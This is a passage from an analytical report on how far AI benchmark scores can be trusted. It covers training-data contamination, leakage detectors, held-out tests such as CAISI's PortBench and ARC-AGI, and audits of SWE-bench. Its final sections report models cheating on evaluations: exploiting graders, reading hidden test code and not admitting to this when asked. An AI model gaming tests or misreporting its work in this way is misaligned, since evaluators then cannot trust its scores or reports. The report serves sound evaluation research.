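where C is the amount of computing used in pretraining and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. C₀ and α describe how quickly the loss falls. They fitted the formula separately for each number of copies. E was 3.59 with no copies and 0.03 with 316. Nearly all the models that had seen even one copy got below 3.59, a level that the formula puts out of reach for clean training of any size. That claim extrapolates from five small models, and one copy did nothing visible for the score.

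Memorized solutions were easily disrupted. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A single wrong token can throw off the rest of a memorized solution, and scores fell most on long solutions. More training on fresh text also weakened the effect of the leaked copies.

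It is hard to say what these results imply for frontier models. Some training runs for Llama 4 used 30 trillion tokens, and one copy of the MATH test is about one part in 20 million of a corpus that size, which suggests that stray copies matter less. But larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, and developers now deliberately produce reworded training examples in bulk. The largest model in either study has 9 billion parameters, so any figure for a closed frontier model is an inference.

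### Detecting leakage from outside

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, so they look for signs in its behaviour that it was trained on test questions. The simplest method is to show the model the first part of a question and see whether it produces the rest. Anand cites an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, which is hard to explain without memorization.

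But the method can flag problems a model has never seen and miss ones it was trained on. Anand tried it on seven open models with problems from AIME 2026, a competition held after all of them were trained. Given 80% of a problem, the models completed 6.2% of these unseen problems exactly, because many of the problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n". Given 60% or less, they completed none. Two models that DeepSeek had built on Qwen2.5-Math completed only 1% to 3% of MATH-500. Anand raises the possibility that further training removed their ability to recite the problems but kept the benefit of having seen them.

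Statistical tools look for weaker traces across a whole dataset. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models, mostly in cases where they knew what the model had trained on. The tools gave the correct verdict in 201 of 335 trials, or 60%. Each failed for its own reason:

- LLM Dataset Inference checks whether a model finds the suspected questions more familiar than similar questions it has certainly not seen. If the two sets differ in style or difficulty, the tool mistakes that for familiarity. It wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had trained on two benchmarks, at all three model sizes.
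- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates artificial text to serve as the unseen set. A typical benchmark is too small to produce convincing text from, and the tool was right in only 12 of 32 trials on samples of that size. With much more text to learn from, it was right in 23.
- CoDeC places other examples from the same dataset in front of a question. They usually help a model with unfamiliar data and don't help with data it already knows. But CoDeC can't tell which part of a dataset a model has seen, and in one group of trials it flagged the training and test parts alike, which made it right exactly half the time.

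*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) separates the two main problems in detecting contamination, a mismatched comparison set and a sample too small to give a conclusive result. A negative result means something different in each case.

A newer tool, described by Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), does much better on open models. It adapts CoDeC's idea but needs only a model's output, not its internal probabilities. On 11 open models with known training data, it identified 89% of the datasets they had trained on, with false alarms limited to 5%. It worked poorly on frontier models. The two Claude models mostly answered in a conversational voice instead of continuing the text, which made their results useless. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that they had very probably trained on looked much like datasets from 2026. Lau and colleagues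 suspect that these models have become too good for the method, because a model that predicts nearly all text well shows little difference between what it has memorized and what it hasn't. For now, a clean result from an outside detector is very weak evidence that a frontier model hasn't trained on a benchmark. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) likewise concludes that detection can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out.

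### Answers found during the test

Leakage during a test is easier to observe, because an agent that searches the web leaves a log of the pages it opened. Han and colleagues examined the logs of three search agents from Perplexity. For about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, the agents found a copy of the test with answers on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions across the benchmarks they tried fell by about 15%. A loss of that size on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total score by about half a percentage point at most.

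Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened a Hugging Face page, but the check covered no other site. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more sites. It reports that Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. For Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, the share of questions with a retrieved answer ranged from about 1% on MedXpertQA to nearly a quarter on MedMCQA, an older benchmark that many exam sites reproduce.

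Wang and colleagues conclude that such leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The 4% appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 whose search results included no benchmark page (20.8%). Those 77 may be harder, and with so few questions the standard error is more than 4 points. The agent retrieved an answer for only three of the 149.

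Rerunning the affected questions with the leaks blocked gives a cleaner estimate. Anthropic did this for two of its models on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, after an improved check flagged 11 answers from each model as reached by unintended means. On the rerun, Claude Opus 4.6 still got 8 of its 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of its 11 right, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Marking all the flagged answers wrong would have overcorrected, since the models could find many of them without the leaks.

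## Independent tests on unseen questions

Outside detection methods cannot rule out that a frontier model trained on a benchmark, so many testers give the model questions it cannot have seen. If it does much worse on those than on the published ones, exposure to the published questions probably raised its score on them. The comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the published ones and the tester runs both the same way.

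### Twins, dated questions and private tests

Testers can control difficulty most easily by writing a new test that closely matches an old one. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school arithmetic problems modelled on the public benchmark GSM8K. They matched the two sets on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how well people did, and they kept the new problems private. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time scored almost the same on both. A harder test would have lowered every model's score, so the drops suggest earlier exposure to the GSM8K problems. The models with the largest drops also tended to assign higher probability to the exact wording of those problems.

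If a tester can't match difficulty this closely, a model that never saw the old test can serve as a reference:

effect of exposure ≈ (old score − new score) for the suspected model − (old score − new score) for the reference model

Suppose the suspected model falls from 90% on the original benchmark to 78% on the new questions, and the reference model falls from 70% to 62%. Difficulty then accounts for about 8 points of the suspected model's 12-point drop, and exposure to the original questions for about 4. Those 4 points are a minimum, because exposure can also raise the score on the new questions, as it did when Spiesberger and colleagues leaked half of MuSR to Olmo 3.

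Another kind of test uses questions published after the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems with their dates, so a tester can plot a model's score month by month. One of DeepSeek's early coding models did much worse on problems that the contest site LeetCode published from September 2023 onward, while most other models showed no comparable drop. Because contest difficulty varies over time, a drop suggests that the model saw earlier problems in training only if it comes at the model's cut-off date and models with other cut-offs don't share it.

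SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, applies the same idea to software repair. It keeps collecting recent bug reports from public projects, runs every model in the same simple harness, and flags results on tasks older than the model. Such tests need constant renewal, and even a new contest problem may resemble many old ones.

A private test has no matched public test to compare scores with, and no date that separates older questions from newer ones. A low score could mean that the public scores were inflated, that the private test is harder, or that it requires a different skill. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, a difference in difficulty could easily be mistaken for leakage. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark's designers made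 the public games easier on purpose.

Testers therefore usually look at the gap between models. If two models have similar scores on public tests but very different scores on a private one, something about the public tests inflates the weaker model's scores, though it is hard to work out what.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, tested the model the same month. CAISI (2026) committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the result. It ran the model on cloud machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To rule out set-up errors, it also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science test GPQA.

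CAISI counts two of the nine tests as held out. One is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. A model gets a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language, and the score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing test SWE-bench, is the suite's public software test. These are six of the nine results, in per cent:

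| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| GPQA | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |

On the other three, all mathematics contests, V4 Pro came within 3 points of GPT-5.5. It was 7 points behind on SWE-bench Verified and 34 behind on PortBench.

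CAISI expressed these differences in months. It used item response theory to place all the models on one scale, where V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, CAISI judged V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The PortBench gap is far too large to be due to chance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report that repeats these results, gives standard errors of 5.4 points for V4 Pro and 2.6 for GPT-5.5, so the difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The gap on SWE-bench Verified barely exceeds its margin of error.

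V4 Pro's scores of 74% on the public test and 44% on the private one are doubtful evidence that DeepSeek trained on the public one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored almost the same, 73% and 41%. All four models rank in the same order on both tests, with wider gaps on PortBench. V4 Pro's widest gap to GPT-5.5, 39 points, is on the hacking test, which CAISI describes as public.

The three low-scoring tests were all ones DeepSeek had not reported. A laboratory can make its model look more advanced by reporting only the tests on which the model does well, even if no questions have leaked. Choosing the set of tests in advance guards against this, whether or not the questions are secret.

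### Objections to the eight-month figure

*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) traces most of CAISI's gap to the same three tests and finds a problem with each. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking tasks and estimated the rest. Nobody else can inspect PortBench. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averaged scores differently from the official leaderboard. The three tests carry half the total weight, because CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, hacking and abstract reasoning each rest on a single test, and PortBench is half of the software area.

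Keeping PortBench secret makes any errors in it harder to find. FrontierMath's problems were also unpublished, and their many errors went unnoticed until an audit. CAISI has said it will describe PortBench in detail, which would help, but outsiders need the tasks themselves to look for errors of that kind.

PortBench also tests a different skill from SWE-bench Verified, rewriting a whole program rather than repairing one. Of two American models, Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 87.1% to 81.0% on SWE-bench Verified but lost by 60.7% to 78.0% on PortBench. A model may be better at one task than the other for reasons unrelated to exposure to the questions.

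Brand and Lambert also object to the harness. CAISI ran its agent tests in a plain loop with a fixed budget, while developers train their models to work in fuller programs such as Claude Code. Reproducing the GPQA score doesn't answer this objection, because GPQA is a multiple-choice test and doesn't measure how well a model worked as an agent in CAISI's set-up. CAISI gave every model the same harness, which is fair in one sense, but the score of a model that depends more on its usual tools would still drop more. They disagree about what better set-ups would show. Brand thinks open models are close to the closed ones, while Lambert thinks the closed ones are further ahead.

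Testers may also have an interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that its index shows a widening gap between the US and China while Artificial Analysis's shows a fairly steady one. An earlier CAISI evaluation also gave models a "CCP alignment score" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party), which doesn't measure ability.

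The best reply is that other people can check much of the work. V4 Pro's weights are public, and so are most of the tests. Estimates from elsewhere also put the lag at more than two months:

- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own paper, puts the model about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. In DeepSeek's internal agent tests it approached the level of Opus 4.5, which was five months old.
- Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested V4 Pro and another Chinese model on hacking tasks and found them similar to closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, as Clark, in *Import AI 465*, reports.
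- Brand and Lambert put the gap between open and closed models at 3 to 7 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI itself gives an average of seven months between Chinese and American models since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

CAISI's eight months is at the high end of these figures, and the way it weighted three disputed tests may explain why. The two-month figure has less support. DeepSeek never explicitly claimed it, and CAISI inferred it from the scores DeepSeek published.

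### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI next tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai said the model's coding ability fell between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, when Opus 4.8 was less than three weeks old. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, then measured 75.3% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 41.7% on the private PortBench. Opus 4.8 scored about 12 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 19 points higher on PortBench, so Z.ai's claim didn't hold in CAISI's set-up even on the public test. Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. That six-month gap isn't strictly comparable with the one for DeepSeek, because the GLM-5.2 results include a new hacking benchmark and leave out ARC-AGI-2.

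The two reports also let us compare successive models from one laboratory. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79% to 87%, more than chance would explain, while the score on PortBench rose only from 60% to 60.7%. The gain may have been specific to bug fixing or to SWE-bench Verified, but the margin of error on the PortBench difference is about 11 points, so that test could easily have missed an 8-point gain.

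Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the announcement shows how much a result can depend on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks in the announcement, of which 24 are vision or agent tests and none concerns hacking. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

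The British and American agencies tested only hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far below the best American models. On ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to step 28.5. These results cover an area that Moonshot's list left out, so they don't contradict any of Moonshot's scores.

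ARC Prize, a non-government tester, tests models on held-out ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Its *Results* page lists Kimi K3 at 60.4% and GPT-5.6, released a week earlier, at 92.5%. According to IntuitionLabs, Opus 4.6 had already scored between 69% and 75% in February, so Kimi K3 was at least five months behind on these puzzles.

scaling01 calculated the lag on two broader scales. On Artificial Analysis's index, in which agent tasks and short coding problems have 58% of the weight, it came to between 1.2 and 1.6 months. On the ECI it came to between 4.4 and 5.3 months, though scaling01 had to work out Kimi K3's position from early results. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned the model to popular benchmarks at the expense of wider ability. He co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, and the pattern would look much the same if Moonshot had simply worked hardest on the kinds of task it reported.

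### ARC-AGI: unseen puzzles in a familiar format

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to make memorization useless by giving every puzzle its own rule. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, publishes some puzzles for practice and holds others back. It calls the set it uses for commercial models semi-private, because the questions have to pass through the companies' servers.

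In December 2024, OpenAI's preview of o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. It had trained on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, which is allowed. The o3 released in April 2025, a different model, scored 53% at medium effort. By then ARC Prize had introduced ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but puzzles with harder rules to work out. The released o3 scored less than 3% on it, though untrained people could still solve the puzzles. Most of o3's gain on the first version therefore didn't carry over to harder puzzles of the same type.

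The second version stayed difficult for about a year. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winner of the 2025 open competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware, scored 24.03%. IntuitionLabs reports that by early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 83.3% and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think 84.6%.

By that time the format was no longer new to the models. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and only ARC's own displays assign a colour to each digit. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize described Gemini 3 using the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of that review, treats this as evidence of overfitting to the benchmark. It shows that ARC material was in the training data, which is unsurprising for puzzles that have been online for years, but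 not that Gemini had seen the hidden puzzles. The model still had to find a new rule for each of those.

Familiarity with the format could still have raised the scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-2 competition. A model that small has very little general knowledge, yet it scored more than ten times as high as the released o3. This suggests that specialization alone can produce a score in the thirties on ARC-AGI-2, so such a score is not evidence of broad ability. The result doesn't show how much of a frontier model's 90% comes from specialization.

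### ARC-AGI-3 and the fall to near zero

In March 2026 ARC Prize changed the format completely with ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into a small game without telling it the rules or the goal. The model receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and must experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with people playing the game for the first time, so a model that finishes a level by long trial and error gets little credit.

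Every frontier model scored below 1% at launch. The best, Opus 4.6, got 0.50%, as Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, recalls. Scores then rose faster than they had on either earlier version. These are some of the results that ARC Prize lists, in per cent:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
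| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21 | 90.2 | 61.4 | 10.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

The last column mixes results from two set-ups. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

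The low scores in spring and summer were therefore partly due to the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of turning on the same two features for GPT-5.6. Three times that model's official score would still be about 23%, or 40% on the easier public games, so the adapter alone doesn't account for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. Without the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also did far better than its predecessor.

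Older models scored much higher with more elaborate software. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, up from 13.33%. The team reran the games that went badly and kept the better score, and it could see the public games while building its software, so scores on the hidden games might have been lower. Even so, a model with no relevant ability could hardly have scored that high.

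The near-zero scores at launch thus don't show that the earlier gains were false, but they do show that a high score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles didn't mean a model could learn any unfamiliar task with the ordinary set-up. GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of the puzzles but scored 7.78% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Models can also rank differently on the two tests. Inkling 2 Small was 20 points ahead of Grok 4.7 on ARC-AGI-2 and behind it on ARC-AGI-3, although differences in set-up may contribute to that.

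Scores on a new benchmark also start low partly because its designers look for tasks that current models fail, since they have little reason to release a test those models already pass. A fall from 90% on one benchmark to 1% on a new one therefore reflects the difference between two sets of tasks, one of them chosen to be hard, and doesn't show how much of the 90% was inflated.

When a test launches, exposure is also least likely and elicitation is at its worst, because nobody has practised the format or found a good set-up for it. Six months later both have changed. By the time ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it had recorded more than a million plays of the games. Laboratories could train on the public games or build similar ones, and they don't disclose whether they did. GPT-6 Astra therefore succeeded on unseen games, but in a format that OpenAI had had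 half a year to prepare for.

Astra's result is still impressive, because with the adapter it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Offline competition entries, which cannot look anything up, have also done well on hidden games. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games.

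With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the best models. The Standard harness still can, and it ranks them in a different order. Faisal reports Standard scores of 81.2% for Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The gain between the two Astra models almost disappears with the adapter, where they score 99.9% and 100%. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

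## Audits of tests and of successful runs

A score on unseen questions can still mislead if the grading is faulty or if the model passed without doing the task. Auditors look for faulty grading by checking each task in a test for correct answers that fail or wrong answers that pass. Evaluators also read records of the model's runs to see how it passed. Software benchmarks have received some of the closest scrutiny of both kinds.

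### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, that one of 12 Python projects has already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The change then has to pass all of the task's hidden tests. Some of these fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the others check that the rest of the program still works.

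This makes grading automatic, but the project's programmers wrote the hidden tests to check one particular fix. A different fix that works just as well can fail them, and the project's maintainers might still reject code that passes.

OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and OpenAI published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Laboratories soon reported scores on it with most major releases.

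### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 progress on the test had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asks whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test. OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

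- In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow and required details that the description never mentioned. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A solution that gives the function any other name fails at once.
- In 26 tasks the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One human fix in a mathematics library had resolved three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
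- The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so the audit was likely to find flaws that lower scores. Any tasks with tests that accept wrong code would more likely be among the 362 that o3 solved reliably, which the audit left out.

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the tasks in training. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns for GPT-5 to try different approaches. All three models reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task after seeing a fragment of its description. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix when given little more than its ID.

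These examples prove that the models had seen some of the fixes, but they don't show how much this raised any score. OpenAI published the most striking cases but not the number of affected tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked the questions, although a second AI judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much. The models could also have learned the fixes without training on the benchmark, since any large collection of public code contains later versions of the same projects.

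One task from the web framework Django gives more direct evidence that the exposure helped. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, and that it would add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

### What a score above 84% means

If a model solved every sound task in SWE-bench Verified and failed all 82 flawed ones, it would score

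(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The best score in February, 80.9%, was only about 14 tasks below that. Progress would have slowed there however fast the models were improving.

Models have since passed the mark. CAISI measured 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is about 435 tasks out of 500. Only 418 are free of the flaws OpenAI found, so Opus 4.8 must have passed at least 17 of the flawed ones. The same sum gives a minimum for any score:

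flawed tasks passed ≥ 500 × score − 418

A model that scored 96% would have passed at least 62 of the 82.

That is possible because most flawed tasks are very hard to pass rather than impossible. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. A model can reproduce the real fix from its training data or look it up during the run. It can also guess a function's name from the project's naming conventions, or fix related problems that the description leaves out, as a thorough programmer might. Some of the engineers' verdicts may also be wrong. A score above 84% therefore doesn't prove contamination, but the extra points come from the tasks where remembering the fix helps most. Reading the model's runs on those tasks is a good first step in finding out how it passed them.

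A model can earn some of its points on flawed tasks and still be better than its score suggests. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, 82 of them flawed, and a model passes 400, or 80%. If 31 of those passes are on flawed tasks, the model solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI also ran its contamination check on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

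Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would add to the total.

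OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trailed Claude Fable 5 on it by 15 points in Anthropic's comparison. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its index of coding agents in June, after finding that some models copied the correct solution from a project's stored history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that replacing SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE raised the total score of OpenAI's Codex program running GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76, moving it ahead of Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests.

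The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, since DeepSWE also has faulty hidden tests. Not every laboratory followed OpenAI's advice. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, still had a section on SWE-bench Verified and Pro.

### Flaws that lower scores and flaws that raise them

OpenAI sorted the faults in SWE-bench Pro into four groups, and only one of them raises scores:

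| Flaw | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Working code fails because it differs from the original fix in some detail | Lowers it |
| Underspecified description | The tests check for requirements that nobody could infer | Lowers it |
| Misleading description | Code that follows the instructions fails | Lowers it |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete code passes | Raises it |

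Even a small fault in a test can cause a correct solution to fail. In one task from the Open Library project, the description calls for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Low-coverage tests can let incorrect code pass. For example, if a task required a website to let people register without an email address, but every hidden test supplied one, code that still requires an address would pass.

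The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1%. Even using the engineers' higher figure, about 180 of the 249 broken tasks had faults that make a correct solution more likely to fail.

The best model must nevertheless have passed at least 36 of those 180 tasks, which a correct solution could easily fail. Its score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks, and only 551 remain without the 180. With the AI agents' figures, the minimum is 26. Good guesses may account for some of these passes, but a model that remembers or copies the original fix would pass without guessing. If only one of two equally good models has seen the fixes, strict tests can therefore lower the other's score and widen the gap between them.

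### Reading the records of runs

To tell whether a particular model exploited a weakness, evaluators need the record of its run, because a task-by-task audit can't show this. The record lists the model's actions and often includes its written reasoning. These records are too long for people to read in bulk, so evaluators have an AI model search them for suspicious behaviour and then check what it finds.

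In late 2025, CAISI described such a search through its own past evaluations. It divided successful cheating into two kinds, using solutions the model shouldn't have had access to and satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, it had run each model once on each of 498 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have fixed the problem, and o3 passed two after looking up a later version of the project. CAISI found no successful cheating on this test by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Marking o4-mini's five passes as failures would lower its score by one percentage point.

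Cheating affected weaker tests more. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a hacking test, several models produced the required effect without exploiting the intended flaw, and different models often found the same loophole in the same task. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, another hacking test, all 14 models sometimes tried to guess the secret answer, but none ever succeeded, so these attempts did not raise their scores.

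Newer models still try to cheat on tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports attempts by every model the British institute examined, in some of its hacking tests. How often models tried did not clearly rise or fall with ability, and AISI attributes the differences between them largely to how each developer trained its models. So a stronger model's score isn't necessarily more inflated by cheating than a weaker one's.

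When AISI asked the models what they had done, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. AISI therefore reviews records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, those results include no undetected cheating. Its automated monitor can miss cases, so the cheating rates it reports are minimums.

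### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

In June 2026, cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's ability almost impossible to measure when METR tested the model before its release. METR used its suite of more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures by task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

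GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some tasks it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests, and in another it got at hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
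| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The estimate can change a lot depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person a day. It solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those runs are left out (three of five) and 80% if they count as success. At 30%, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is below a day, while at 60% or 80% it is above a day. If a model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks in the suite, that length has to be extrapolated.

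None of METR's three figures is a sound estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. The model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, in which case that figure is too low. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and produces an estimate far beyond the task lengths at which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding those runs, which would be reasonable if the model cheated at random, removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting estimate has an uncertainty range of under two working days to more than five working years.

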